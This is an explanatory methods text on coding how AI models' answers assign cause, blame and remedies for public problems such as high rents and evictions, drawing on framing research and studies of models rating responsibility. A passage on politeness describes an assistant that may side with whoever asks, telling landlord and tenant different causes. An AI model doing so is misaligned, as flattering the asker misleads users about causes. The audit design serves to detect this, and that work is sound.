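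*Discursive Actor Attribution Analysis* (Roose, Kousis and Sommer, 2014), an earlier paper on the same method, explains why the method uses statements instead of a fixed set of frames. Researchers who define frames in advance rely on what they already know about a debate, and may make the frames more logically consistent than the debate is. In a new crisis, they have no settled debate to draw on. An auditor who asks an assistant about a problem that appeared last month faces much the same difficulty.

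### Heroes, villains and victims

A variant uses categories from storytelling. Otmakhova and Frermann (2025), in *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*, had coders choose at most one main hero, one main villain and one main victim in each of 100 American news articles about climate change. Coders also assigned each character a type, such as "government" or "science experts", and decided which role the article focused on.

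They assigned the roles from each article's perspective, which can differ from what its topic suggests. One article mentions that rising temperatures have strained species but goes on to argue that the animals are doing well. Otmakhova and Frermann coded the sceptical researchers it praises as the hero and environmental activists as the villain, and gave the animals no role. A coder who considered only the mention of strain would have made the animals the victims and humanity the villain.

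These codes had little systematic relation to the five frames that Semetko and Valkenburg's questions measure. For example, an article with an economic frame might argue that the economy needs fossil fuels or warn about the economic cost of climate change.

Roles such as villain and hero would suit an audit that asks for opinion columns or campaign speeches. They suit explanations less well, because an answer about rents may give six causes of roughly equal weight, and a coder who picked one villain would have to discard the other five. The roles also do not match the categories of cause and treatment. A council that has blocked new homes and ought to approve them is a villain for its past decisions and perhaps a hero for its future ones.

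A villain may be something that cannot be at fault. Otmakhova and Frermann also had a language model code 42 speeches on COVID-19 by the leaders of Germany, Britain and Australia, and it consistently coded the pandemic as the villain.

### A codebook for assistants' answers

Statements are the best unit for most audits of assistants. An answer to "Why are rents so high?" consists largely of causes and remedies, so coders should find far more than 1.4 statements in it. Researchers can also combine statements later to see whether an answer mentions government or how many of its causes are societal. If they record only "societal: yes", they have to reread the answer to find out that it named investors as a cause.

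The newspaper rules need some changes. An assistant is the sender of everything in its answer unless it attributes a view to someone else, so coders need to note the sender only in those cases. Coders also need to record incomplete statements. *Codebook for Discursive Actor Attribution Analysis* (Roose, Kousis and colleagues, 2015) tells coders to record nothing if the text has no identifiable addressee, with exceptions for protests and for policy demands in Reuters reports. Under that rule, a coder would skip "supply has not kept up with demand" and "more homes are needed". If an assistant wrote nine sentences like these and one blaming greedy landlords, only the one about landlords would be recorded, so an assistant that rarely names a culprit would appear to do so almost always.

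Coders also need to keep causes stated without evaluation, because an audit should measure the difference between causing a problem and being at fault for it. The table gives a codebook with these changes. Coders fill in one row of data for each attribution statement.

| Field | What the coder records | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The exact words, then a category such as "local government", "landlords and investors", "renters" or "the user" | If the answer names no actor, record the condition it names |
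| Link | Cause or treatment | For a treatment, add whether the actor should act (duty) or can act (ability) |
| Judgement | Blame or bare cause | Blame needs wording that says an actor did wrong or neglected a duty; leave blank for treatments |
| Specificity | Named or generic | "The Bank of England" is named; "central banks" is generic; leave blank if there is no actor |
| Voice | Asserted or reported | For a reported view, copy the words that say whose view it is |
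| Agency | Explicit or agentless | Agentless means that no person, group or organisation is said to do anything |
| Direction | Affirmed or denied | "Investors are not the main reason" is a denied cause |
| Target | The cause that a remedy would act on | Fill in only for treatments, and only if the answer gives that cause |

A new statement starts when the actor, the link or the problem changes. Roose and colleagues split lists of actors, so a minister who accuses Britain and Finland of blocking reforms makes two attributions. The same rule works for "cities and investors". They count an attribution once, even if the speaker repeats it in the same article. Counting repetitions once is useful with assistants, which often put a cause in a heading, explain it underneath and mention it again in a closing summary. Coders should note the repetitions in a separate column.

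Coders need plenty of practice examples to distinguish blaming an actor from merely naming it as a cause. "Cities restrict building" describes what cities do, while "Cities have recklessly choked off building" also judges them. "Cities have refused to allow new flats" is harder to code, but it counts as blame only if the answer adds something more, such as that the cities had promised to allow them. Coders should not infer blame from the fact that high rents are bad, or from a recommendation that somebody act.

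Coders also need some practice with agentless wording. "Emissions rose" on its own describes a trend. In "the climate is warming because emissions rose", it is a cause, and the coder records emissions as a condition with no actor. "Oil companies and drivers burned more fuel" describes much the same events but gives the user two groups to hold responsible. Passive sentences such as "too few homes were built" are also agentless.

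Coders will often know who was behind an agentless cause, but they should not add the agent themselves. Roose and colleagues let coders use information from elsewhere in the same article but not outside knowledge, and that rule is sensible here too. If an answer says there is a housing shortage and explains two sentences later that cities created it by restricting construction, the coder records one explicit cause, the cities. If the answer never explains the shortage, the cause stays agentless.

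In an answer about how to lower rents, "Rent caps can discourage landlords from building" is an argument against a remedy, though it is worded as a causal statement about landlords. The simplest solution is to code it as a denied treatment, with government as the actor if the answer says government would impose the cap. Gerhards and colleagues would have coded it as a forecast, a category that made up about 15 percent of their causal statements. The Eurozone codebook no longer separates assigning responsibility from rejecting it, because coders often couldn't distinguish praise for an actor from a denial that the actor had failed. In an audit about problems, praise is rarer and denials such as "investors are not the main reason" matter more, so it is worth coding assignments and rejections separately.

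### One answer, coded

Suppose a user asks why rents have gone up and what can be done, and the assistant replies:

"Rents rose because cities restrict building and investors buy homes. Some economists blame low interest rates. Governments should permit more construction, and renters can share."

These three sentences contain five attribution statements, all of them affirmed.

| Statement | Actor or condition | Link | Judgement | Specificity | Voice | Agency |
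|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cities restrict building | Local government | Cause | Bare cause | Generic | Asserted | Explicit |
| 2. Investors buy homes | Landlords and investors | Cause | Bare cause | Generic | Asserted | Explicit |
| 3. Low interest rates | Interest rates (condition) | Cause | Bare cause | – | Reported ("some economists") | Agentless |
| 4. Governments should permit construction | Government, level unspecified | Treatment (duty) | – | Generic | Asserted | Explicit |
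| 5. Renters can share | Renters | Treatment (ability) | – | Generic | Asserted | Explicit |

"Cities" here must mean city governments, because the inhabitants don't issue building permits. Roose and colleagues similarly read "Brussels" as the European Union when the context supports it. The "governments" in statement 4 could be the city governments or national ones that overrule them, so the coder gives them a separate category instead of assuming that the assistant wants the cities to correct their own mistake.

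Statement 3 contains the word "blame" but is a bare cause. People use the verb loosely for any cause, as when they blame the weather for a late train, and an interest rate can't be at fault. If the economists had blamed the central bank for keeping rates low, the coder would record an explicit actor and then check the rest of the sentence for whether they thought the bank had done wrong. A program that searched for "blame" would wrongly find it in the one causal statement that has no actor.

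The target field shows which causes the answer leaves without a remedy. Permitting construction would act on the cities' restrictions, so statement 4 has statement 1 as its target. Sharing a flat lowers what each renter pays but acts on none of the three causes. Nothing in the answer would act on statement 2, which says that investors helped push up rents. The assistant doesn't ask investors to do anything differently or suggest that a government tax or limit their purchases. Low interest rates have no remedy either. Renters did nothing to cause the problem, but the assistant tells them how to cope with it.

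Coders who supply arguments missing from an answer will supply different ones. For example, a coder who knows some economics might reason that more construction would also make homes a less attractive investment, so statement 4 deals with the investors too. That reasoning may be correct, but it isn't in the answer.

A gap like this in one short answer means little, because the assistant had room for only two remedies and three causes. But if it proposed no remedy for investors in most of a few hundred answers, and nearly always proposed one for zoning, users would consistently get the impression that something can be done about zoning but not about investors. The comparison only makes sense for questions that ask for remedies.

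The other methods would miss most of this. On Semetko and Valkenburg's scale the answer scores 0.75, because it gets 1 on everything except the reversed question about individuals and groups. The score would stay the same if the assistant added a tax on investors. A list of levels would show mainly societal causes and a mixture of societal and individual solutions. This resembles the pattern Islam and Fitzgerald found, but it doesn't show which societal cause was left without a remedy. A coder of narrative roles would have to choose between cities and investors as the villain.

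### "We", "society" and "the market"

Assistants often write sentences like "we need to build more homes". In a newspaper column, "we" usually means the readers, the country or the paper. An assistant isn't a citizen or tenant anywhere, and the user may live in any country, so its "we" could mean voters, governments, builders or humanity. Roose and colleagues accept vague actors only if coders can tell their nationality and which part of society they belong to. This rule allows "the majority of Greeks" but excludes "critics", and it would usually exclude the assistant's "we" too.

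Answers commonly recommend action by saying that "we" should do something, without saying who "we" are. The codebook should have a category for these sentences called "unspecified collective", because leaving them out would lose those recommendations and assigning them to government would be a guess. Coders use the category unless the answer explains the word, as in "we as voters". The sentence has a grammatical actor, so it counts as explicit, but the researcher can report the category separately from actors that someone could hold to account.

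The codebook also needs a category for "you", the user, which newspaper codebooks have had little reason to include. The remedy is the same in "renters can share" and "you could find a flatmate", but the second assigns it to the user. Advice on finding a flatmate answers the question if the user asked about their own rent, but if they asked about rents in general, it treats a public problem as a private one.

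Researchers use "society" in two ways, which causes confusion. In the health studies, the societal level consists of laws, institutions and public programmes. In the Eurozone codebook, "society" is a category for the people of a country, such as most Germans. The sentence "society has failed young renters" could fit either meaning. It contains blame, since failing someone implies a duty, but the blame falls on everyone rather than on a particular actor. Coders should put it with the unspecified collectives, not with criticism of the government.

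Under the same codebook, coders treat "the market" as an actor if the text gives it a human activity, as in "the market punishes the government", and if the word is neither a figurative name for identifiable actors nor a moral principle. When the market is the sender of a demand, they also record who is speaking for it. But they would not code the statement that health experts blame rising poverty for declining public health, because the statement doesn't present poverty as doing anything.

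Coding an abstraction as an actor whenever a sentence presents it as acting makes sense for a study of how public debate turns abstractions into actors, but it would make an audit's results depend too much on style. "The market pushed rents up" would count as an attribution to an actor and "rents rose because of market conditions" would not, although a user learns the same thing from both. Coders should record "the market" as a condition in both sentences and mark them as agentless, unless the answer makes clear whom it means, for example by describing the market as "the large landlords who set prices in the city centre".

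Researchers who prefer to preserve the difference in wording can add a column for conditions described as if they were people. Keeping the exact words in the actor field lets researchers change such decisions later without recoding everything.

### Reporting a view and holding it

Most attributions in news reports belong to the people the reporters quote. When a newspaper reports that a minister blames the Commission, Gerhards and colleagues code the minister as the sender. They count journalists as senders only when the journalists evaluate something themselves. Journalists made 8.5 percent of the attributions in the factual articles they coded and 58.3 percent of those in opinion pieces.

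That works because the minister exists and said it. But when an assistant writes "Some economists blame low interest rates", it has chosen the view, the group that holds it and the word "some", and it may have had no particular economist in mind. The phrase could be an honest summary of a real disagreement or a way to mention a cause without endorsing it. Strict newspaper rules would exclude the sentence because nobody could say which country these economists come from. Assigning the view to the assistant would also be wrong, because an assistant that lists what several groups think hasn't agreed with all of them.

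When the assistant attributes a causal claim to someone else, the codebook keeps the statement and marks it as reported. The verb usually shows whether the assistant endorses the claim. "Economists argue", "claim" or "blame" attributes the view to the economists without endorsing it. "Economists have shown" or "as economists point out" commits the assistant to the view, so the coder records an assertion. "Some people blame investors, but investors own too few homes to matter" contains two statements, a reported cause and an asserted denial of that cause.

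The sentence that introduces a list can change how a whole answer is coded. Suppose an assistant begins with "Experts disagree, but they commonly point to the following causes" and then gives five causes in plain sentences. Each would look like an assertion if read alone, but the introduction presents them all as other people's explanations, so coders should mark all five as reported. If the introduction is "Several factors contribute", which attributes the causes to nobody, coders should mark them as assertions. An assistant that changes its usual introduction after an update will therefore appear to have become more or less cautious about every cause at once. Researchers can check for this by recording the introduction separately.

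Researchers should count causes twice, once including the causes a model attributes to other people and once excluding them, and see whether the ranking changes. The first count matters because users still read those attributed causes. Suppose one assistant tends to write "zoning has held back building, and some activists blame landlords", while another writes "landlords have raised rents, and some economists blame zoning". Both mention zoning and landlords equally often, but the first presents zoning as a cause in its own voice and attributes the blame on landlords to activists, while the second does the opposite. The difference might be justified if the evidence for one cause is much stronger, but coders can't detect it unless they record whose view each statement is.

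## Episodic and thematic coding

Communication researchers often use a much quicker code than the one just described. It records only whether a text is episodic, like a story about a family sleeping in its car, or thematic, like a story about the national poverty rate, and ignores who is said to have caused the problem. The code became popular because Iyengar's experiments linked episodic stories to holding individuals responsible and thematic ones to holding society responsible. If the same link held for assistants, an auditor could skip most of the coding of causes and remedies.

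### The rule and the poverty experiments

*Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News* (Ostfeld and Mutz, 2014) describes how Iyengar applied the distinction. An episodic story about poverty showed a particular person or family in economic hardship. Iyengar edited the thematic stories to remove every mention or image of an individual poor person. News outside the laboratory usually mixes the two, because reporters present a worker who loses a job as an example of unemployment and will probably give the national figure as well. Coders therefore classify a story by whether it contains a specific case, regardless of how many statistics it includes.

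Iyengar (1987), *Television News and Citizens' Explanations of National Affairs*, reported the first of the experiments. According to online class notes on the paper (2008), people watched seven news stories, only one of which Iyengar varied, and then answered open-ended questions. This format matters for an audit because viewers had to name causes themselves, as an assistant does, instead of rating a list.

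Viewers of thematic stories tended to attribute the problem to failed government programmes, the political climate or the economy. Viewers of episodic stories about poverty more often held the poor responsible for causing it. Framing had a similar effect on treatment responsibility, meaning who viewers thought should fix the problem. Gross (2007), in *The Interaction of Priming and Framing in the Mass Media*, summarizes Iyengar's results as showing that thematic frames lead people to hold society responsible for both causing and correcting a problem, while episodic frames lead them to expect the people affected to improve themselves.

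This surprised people who worked in news and politics. Ostfeld and Mutz recount that Ronald Reagan objected to television interviews with people who had been laid off ("some fellow out in South Succotash"), apparently because he expected an interview with one unemployed man to hurt a president more than a statistic would. In Iyengar's unemployment experiment, however, viewers who saw an unemployed person supported Reagan more than viewers who saw a report on high unemployment.

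Accounts differ on how solid the poverty result is. Iyengar reported that television framing significantly influenced people's explanations. *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes* (Springer and Harwood, 2014) describes the differences as in the predicted direction but not statistically significant. Both could be right if only some comparisons reached significance, which would fit Ostfeld and Mutz's description of the findings as highly variable.

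Ostfeld and Mutz also point out that Iyengar took his stories from real television news, so the episodic and thematic versions differed in pictures, language and much of their information. A story about one unemployed Black man might be paired with a report on unemployment that didn't mention anyone's race. If viewers of the two stories gave different causes for unemployment, the reason could be the presence of a person, but it could also be the man's race or something the reporter said.

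### The effect depends on the person

Iyengar's own later results on poverty suggest that an episodic story can push attributions toward the individual or toward society, and that the direction depends a good deal on who the story is about. Gross reports that people blamed the poor person more if that person was a single mother, not white, or highly educated, and blamed society more if the person was married, white, or had little schooling. After a story about an unemployed white man, viewers were less likely to attribute poverty across the country to individual failings.

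Psychologists who study charity have found what looks like the opposite of Iyengar's main result. They describe a misfortune to people and change only whether it happened to a named individual or a group, for example "Jill has" or "dozens of women have" contracted a rare disease. People generally want to give more help to Jill. These experiments control the text far better than Iyengar's could. But many people think someone is to blame for poverty, whereas nobody is to blame for a rare disease.

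Ostfeld and Mutz tried to reconcile the two literatures with an experiment on immigration policy, using a national sample of white Americans. Compared with otherwise identical stories about unidentified victims, stories that identified particular victims increased readers' support for policies that would help the victims, but only if the victim was very similar to the reader. Identifying a dissimilar victim reduced support. The experiment measured policy opinion, so it doesn't directly show whom readers held responsible.

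Springer and Harwood randomly assigned students to read one of four articles. Three argued for abolishing Social Security, the American public pension. One of these made the case with statistics, one with the example of a 73-year-old chief executive retiring by choice, and one with the example of a 65-year-old with a high school education who had to retire because of memory problems. The fourth article was about bees. The students then rated, from 1 to 5, how much responsibility older adults have for financing their retirement and how much the government has for supplementing it. Springer and Harwood analysed the answers of 197 students.

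| Article | Individual responsibility | Government responsibility | Support for Social Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 4.12 | 3.08 | 3.58 |
| Man with memory problems | 3.87 | 3.43 | 3.48 |
| Statistics | 3.62 | 3.43 | 3.81 |
| Bees | 3.96 | 3.39 | 3.74 |

Both men lowered support for Social Security compared with the statistics, but only the chief executive reliably changed whom the students held responsible. Students given the example of the man with memory problems held government exactly as responsible as students given the statistics did, and his effect on how responsible they held individuals was too small to distinguish from chance. Springer and Harwood suggest that he undermined his own argument, since a man who can no longer work is a good reason to have a public pension.

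Students who read about bees instead of pensions rated individual responsibility at 3.96, closer to the rating from those who read about the chief executive than to the rating from those who read the statistics. So the gap between the chief executive and statistics groups may come more from the thematic article lowering ratings of individual responsibility than from the episodic one raising them, although the difference between the statistics and bee groups was only marginally significant.

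Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to episodic framing in general. The men in the articles were advocates who praised hard work and self-reliance, so the students read an argument for individual responsibility along with a personal story. The students also considered the two men equally typical of older people, although Springer and Harwood had designed one to fit the stereotype and the other to break it. Something about the chief executive made a difference, but it could have been his money, his health or a detail such as his leather chair.

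### What responsibility frames do to readers

Health researchers have run most of the later experiments, and Temmann and colleagues reviewed 12 of them. The clearest result comes from the five that measured support for health policies. Stories that stressed individual responsibility generally lowered support, while stories that stressed society's responsibility raised it. In two experiments by Barry and colleagues, for instance, readers of news about one obese child were less willing to support policies against childhood obesity.

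Six experiments measured whom readers held responsible, and their results conflict. Two found what Iyengar would have predicted. In another, by Sun and colleagues, readers held society more responsible for obesity after reading an article about society's role, but an article about the individual's role had no effect. Coleman, Thorson and Wilkins found no significant effect of societal articles on attributions for obesity, diabetes, immigrants' health or smoking. Major found that stories about one person with depression led readers to attribute more of the cause to society. Those stories also presented insurance as a solution, which may explain the result.

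Major's result illustrates the review's main criticism of this literature. Eight of the studies it covers treated "episodic" and "individual responsibility" as the same thing, and only one defined them independently. This confusion also made the review's own coding unreliable. Its coders' agreement on which level of responsibility each experiment had manipulated was 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If trained coders can't tell from a published description which kind of frame an experiment tested, readers can't easily assign its results to either kind.

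A later experiment separates episodic framing from individual responsibility. In *Effects of Health Responsibility Frames*, Temmann, Reifegerste and colleagues had 1,088 people in Germany read an online article about a fictitious 50-year-old woman with either type 2 diabetes or depression. One version presented her illness as a matter of behaviour such as diet or stress management, a second emphasized her family and friends, and a third emphasized conditions in society. A control version covered genetics, symptoms and medical treatment. Each article told the woman's story, so a coder following Iyengar's rule would mark them all as episodic.

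The readers nevertheless reacted differently. They rated their agreement that social and societal factors were responsible on a seven-point scale, and the average was 4.70 for the version about society, 4.72 for the version about family and friends, 4.22 for the version about behaviour and 4.19 for the control. Which article people read explained about 4 percent of the variation in their answers, a modest effect, but coders using only the episodic code would have missed it completely. The readers' answers depended on which causes and remedies the article named, and coders can record those only by coding statements.

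All of these experiments used news stories or similar texts, so they don't show whether an assistant's answer changes whom its readers hold responsible. A user who asked the question might pay more attention to the answer than someone who came across an article, and can also reply that the answer is wrong. Evidence that assistants change people's opinions wouldn't be enough to show that they change attributions of responsibility, because either can change without the other. In the experiment by Coleman and colleagues, readers became more supportive of health policies without any significant change in whom they held responsible.

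A direct test could copy the German design. Researchers would edit one assistant's answer about high rents into versions that name landlords, planning rules or tenants' choices as the main cause. Before and after reading, participants would say who is responsible for high rents and who should do something about them. A second group would ask an assistant the question themselves and receive one of the same answers. Comparing the two groups would show whether asking the question makes a difference.

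### Why the code says little about assistants

An assistant asked why rents are high will probably give a general, thematic answer. It may mention supply, interest rates and investors, but there is no reason for it to describe a particular tenant. If 97 of 100 answers from one model are thematic and 98 of 100 from another, the code barely distinguishes the models, even though one may blame councils and the other landlords. Before deciding whether to use the code, an auditor could check fifty answers to see how often assistants answer in general terms. The problem would be smaller for writing requests, since a blog post may well open with a struggling family.

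A thematic answer can attribute responsibility to anyone or anything. "Household debt is rising because people buy things they cannot afford" describes a general trend and places responsibility for it on individuals. Someone coding newspaper stories could perhaps assume that thematic ones are usually about policy or the economy, but an auditor shouldn't assume the same of an assistant's answers.

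The few specific cases in assistants' answers would raise problems that Iyengar's rule was not written to handle. Assistants sometimes invent an example, such as "imagine a nurse who earns £2,400 a month and pays £1,300 in rent". The nurse has no name and doesn't exist, but the passage still presents the problem through one person's situation. An answer might also mention Berlin's rent cap of 2020, which is both a particular event and a policy. For an audit that includes writing requests, it would be enough to record whether an answer contains a real person, an invented person or a named event, and to report these separately from the attributions.

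In conversations with an assistant, the user usually supplies the episode. People describe their own eviction, their father's diabetes or their daughter's school, and ask what went wrong or what to do. The user therefore makes the choice between a case and a trend that a producer makes in television news. For this reason, it makes more sense to treat "episodic" and "thematic" as properties of the question and see how the answer changes.

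### A paired design

The simplest version pairs two questions about the same problem, such as "I was evicted, what went wrong?" and "Why are evictions rising?" The auditor asks each model both questions many times and codes the causes and remedies in every answer. If a model's answers cite landlords and housing policy for the general question but the tenant's budgeting for the personal one, responsibility has shifted in the direction Iyengar found among television viewers.

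However, besides the presence of a person, the two questions differ in that one asks about a single event and the other about a trend, and these can have different causes. A particular tenant may have lost a flat because of two missed payments. Missed payments can explain a rise in evictions only if more tenants are missing them, and that increase would itself need explaining. An accurate assistant would give different causes in the two answers without holding tenants any more responsible in one than in the other.

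Adding two intermediate questions helps to separate these differences. In the table, "Dana" is an invented tenant.

| Question | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|
| "Why are evictions rising?" | – |
| "Dana was evicted last month. Why are evictions rising?" | A person appears |
| "Dana was evicted last month. What went wrong?" | The question is about the case, not the trend |
| "I was evicted last month. What went wrong?" | The person evicted is asking |

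The questions in the first two rows come closest to what Iyengar wanted to test, because the assistant has to explain the same trend with and without a person in the prompt. Everything else in the prompt stays the same, which avoids the main weakness of the television experiments. If the answers to these two questions name the same causes in the same proportions, but the answers to the third question differ, the likely reason is that one eviction and a rising number of evictions have different explanations.

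The personal questions need some facts, because without them an assistant can only ask for details or list possibilities ("you may have fallen behind, or your landlord may have wanted to sell"). For example, each version that mentions the eviction could add that the landlord had raised the rent by 25 percent, the employer had cut the tenant's hours, the tenant fell two months behind, and the tenant missed the court hearing. Any of these could answer "what went wrong", and they suggest that different actors are responsible. The auditor can then see which facts the assistant picks out, which it puts first, and whether it adds a cause the prompt didn't mention, such as a lack of legal protection for tenants. The order of the facts should vary between prompts, because the assistant may favour whatever comes first or last.

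Dana's characteristics need to vary as well. Changing the person changed the effect in Iyengar's results and in Springer and Harwood's, so an audit with one tenant might only measure how a model responds to that tenant. Using names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds, and varying marital status and employment, would show whether a model blames some people more readily than others. Auditors would do better to use thirty tenants a few times each than one tenant several hundred times.

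Politeness could hide part of the effect. An assistant that avoids criticising users may mention the missed hearing to someone asking about Dana but leave it out when the tenant asks. Researchers can check for this by asking as the landlord: "I had to evict my tenant last month. What went wrong?" If the assistant stresses the missed payments to the landlord and the rent increase to the tenant, it is siding with whoever asks, and the answers about Dana better show what it says when neither party is present.

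### Advice is not an accusation

The most serious confound in this design is that people who describe their own problem usually need help. Suppose the assistant replies to the evicted tenant:

"Your landlord raised the rent just as your hours fell, and the court ruled against you because you missed the hearing. You may still be able to have the case reopened, so I suggest calling a legal aid office today."

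The only remedy here is an action for the tenant to take. Under the statement codebook, it is a treatment with the user as its actor, so an auditor who counted treatment statements would report that the model assigns all the responsibility for dealing with evictions to tenants. The same model might recommend rent subsidies and free lawyers when asked why evictions are rising, and say nothing about what tenants should do. The advice to the tenant is just useful help, since the assistant can't tell the city council to do anything and a tenant with days left to act has little use for a proposal to reform housing law. But the difference between the two answers would look like a very large framing effect.

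Treatment responsibility is about the public problem, while advice is about what one person can do in one instance of it. A doctor can tell a pedestrian with a broken leg to keep weight off it without implying that the pedestrian caused the accident or that pedestrians are responsible for road safety. The codebook therefore needs another field to record whether a remedy would relieve this person's situation or the general problem. "Call a legal aid office" is a remedy for the person's situation, and "cities should pay for tenants' lawyers" is a remedy for the general problem. Only remedies for the general problem should be used to compare responses to the personal and general questions.

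Coders will have the most trouble with advice that carries a judgement. "You should have gone to the hearing" implies that the tenant neglected a duty, which counts as blame under the codebook's rule. "You could have asked for a payment plan" implies only that the tenant was able to prevent the eviction. In Malle and colleagues' theory, blame also requires the observer to think that the tenant was obliged to ask, so coders should record the omission as a cause without blame. "Next time, keep three months' rent in savings" is more ambiguous, because it implies that savings would have prevented the eviction but is also ordinary financial advice. Coders could mark such sentences as preventive advice and leave the causal columns empty unless the answer explicitly attributes the eviction to a lack of savings.

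The auditor can also reduce the need for advice by changing the question. For example, the user could say that Dana was evicted three years ago and has since found another flat, so Dana no longer needs legal aid. If the assistant still explains the eviction mainly by Dana's missed payments, it is making a claim about causes. Alternatively, the user could ask "What caused this?" in one conversation and "What should I do now?" in another, so that advice doesn't crowd out the explanation in a short answer. Telling the assistant not to give advice would be simpler, but few real users do that, and it might prompt the assistant to defend or console the user instead.

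Even after these corrections, a model may mention public remedies much less often in personal conversations than in general ones. This difference would be worth reporting, because someone who only asks about their own eviction would rarely hear that a policy might have prevented it. It would show what the model tells users, but the auditor would need further evidence, such as causal statements or blame, to claim that the model holds tenants responsible.

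### Models as judges of individual cases

Researchers have also asked models directly how responsible a particular person is. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) used cases of patients competing for a scarce treatment. In the main set, Patients A and B both need a kidney, but only Patient B has a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. They compared the models' ratings with those that people had given in an earlier study.

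People rated Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour itself at an average of 4.42 on a five-point scale, and the models averaged 4.43. Models with extended reasoning also gave ratings close to people's for the patient's responsibility for the illness and for being denied the kidney. Models without it gave lower ratings on both.

When the question was about fault, however, the results changed. Both kinds of model were much less likely than people to agree that it was Patient B's own fault that the kidney went to someone else. This is a reason to keep blame in its own column when coding free text, since a model that readily calls someone responsible may not readily say that the person is at fault. But the questions about fault differed in more than wording. They came from a separate set of scenarios, which used a seven-point scale and in which the patient had always given up the harmful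 behaviour.

People and models differed most over who should get the kidney. Among people, 67.6 percent chose Patient A, compared with 9.4 percent of answers from reasoning models and 24.7 percent from other models. Most configurations chose at random in nearly every session. They also rated deciding by the patient's behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9). Most models that rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random acknowledged the responsibility in their reasoning, then set it aside for the sake of fairness. Llama 4 Scout, however, gave the kidney to Patient A almost every time, and GPT-5.4 mini gave it to Patient B in about a fifth of its answers.

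An auditor of answers about eviction should expect a similar separation between judgements about cause and judgements about help. A model could consistently name missed payments as the cause of an eviction and recommend public help for the tenant. Coders would misread those answers if they inferred the model's position on help from the cause it named, as coders who believe that people must deserve help might.

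The models in this study answered as simulated participants in a psychology experiment, choosing from fixed options and giving a numerical rating. If a patient asked an assistant "Did I do this to myself?", the assistant might well avoid the question. So the ratings show what judgements these models produce when a researcher insists on one, but not how often an assistant would volunteer one.

Yu and colleagues, whose artillery strike story illustrated the difference between responsibility and blame, cover a wider range of situations. Besides scenarios modelled on classic psychology experiments, they used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. They shortened the posts and replaced the people with fictional characters. The user is then no longer part of the conflict, so a model has nobody to advise or please, much as in the question about Dana's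 old eviction.

Grok 4.3, the best of the 32 models, chose the same one of four levels of responsibility or blame as the human experts 58 percent of the time. This result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers had kept only the questions on which both experts agreed. Models did better at ranking the people in a story. Most models' rankings matched the human ranking more closely for blame than for responsibility, although their exact levels matched less often for blame. A model can apparently agree with people that a platoon leader deserves more blame than a general while disagreeing about how much blame either deserves. An audit that asks for ratings should therefore give more weight to the ranking, such as whether a model blames tenants more than landlords, than to the exact level, such as whether it rates the tenants' blame "low" or "medium".

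Ratings of this kind could complement the coding of free text. After collecting answers to "What went wrong?", the auditor would give the same model the same facts in a fresh conversation and ask it to rate how responsible, and how much to blame, the tenant, the landlord and the employer each were. The conversation should be fresh because a model that has just explained an eviction by missed payments may adjust its ratings to match. If the model rates the landlord as most to blame but opens most of its free answers with the tenant's missed payments, those answers would give users a different impression from its ratings, perhaps because the model puts first whatever the user can still do something about.

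Both studies also suggest which facts in the eviction prompts need the most care. In the kidney scenarios, people's ratings hardly depended on whether the patient could have known that the behaviour was dangerous. Nearly every model configuration was more sensitive to this, and the models assigned much less responsibility and fault when the patient had no access to the information. They were about as lenient when another person or an AI system had wrongly told the patient that there was no risk. Yu and colleagues altered the internal activity of five small open models and found that strengthening the representation of an obligation tended to raise the responsibility and blame the models assigned. A tenant who "missed the hearing" may have ignored a letter or never received one, and an assistant may make different assumptions about this in different answers. One version of the prompt should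 therefore state that the tenant ignored the letter, and another that the tenant never received it.

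## Turning coded answers into scores

The simplest score is the percentage of answers that mention a given actor. It works reasonably well for newspaper articles, which contain few attribution statements. But an assistant asked why carbon emissions are still so high may mention governments, companies and individuals every time. Two assistants that do this both score 100 percent for all three actors, even if one writes mostly about oil companies and the other mostly about people's driving. Because the present/absent code is saturated (already at its maximum), it can't show this difference in emphasis.

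### Prominence and spread

Several other scores can show the difference. A researcher calculates them separately for causes and remedies, after removing denied statements, and then averages them over all the answers. For one actor *a* in one answer:

- **Share of statements** = n(a) / N, where n(a) is the number of statements that name *a* and N is the number that name any actor.
- **Share of words** = w(a) / W, where w(a) is the number of words in the passages about *a* and W is the number in the passages about any actor.
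- **Rank-weighted share** = (1/r(a)) / Σ(1/r(b)), where r(a) is 1 if *a* is the first actor in the answer, 2 if *a* is the second, and so on, and the sum covers every actor *b* in the answer.
- **First-named** = 1 if r(a) = 1, and 0 otherwise.
- **Entropy** = −Σ p(b) ln p(b), where p(b) is the share of statements that name actor *b*. This measures how evenly the answer spreads its statements over the actors, so there is one value for the whole answer.

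The table applies them to two invented assistants, each of which always answers the same way. Where there are three numbers, they are for governments, companies and individuals, in that order.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Order of first appearance | Governments, companies, individuals | Companies, governments, individuals |
| Statements | 3, 5, 2 | 5, 3, 2 |
| Words | 100, 60, 40 | 90, 80, 30 |
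| Answers that mention companies | 100% | 100% |
| Companies' share of statements | 50% | 30% |
| Companies' share of words | 30% | 40% |
| Companies' rank-weighted share | 27% | 55% |
| Answers that name companies first | 0% | 100% |
| Entropy, divided by its maximum | 0.94 | 0.94 |

A emphasizes companies more than B does when measured by share of statements, but B emphasizes them twice as much as A when measured by rank-weighted share. Neither score is wrong. A starts with governments and then briefly lists oil companies, airlines, carmakers, utilities and banks, which count as five statements because the codebook splits lists of actors. B starts with companies, but names only three kinds and explains each at more length.

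An actor's share of statements depends on how finely the answer divides that actor. "Industry" counts as one statement and "airlines, carmakers and banks" as three, although a reader may not notice much difference. The score also leaves out statements about causes with no actor, so the researcher should report how many there were.

Counting words avoids the problem with lists but gives wordier attributions more weight. The method comes from research on how visible websites are in the answers that search engines write. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, divide the number of words in the sentences that cite a source by the number in the whole answer. If a sentence cites two sources, each gets half its words. An auditor can likewise split the words in "governments and companies have both moved slowly" equally between governments and companies.

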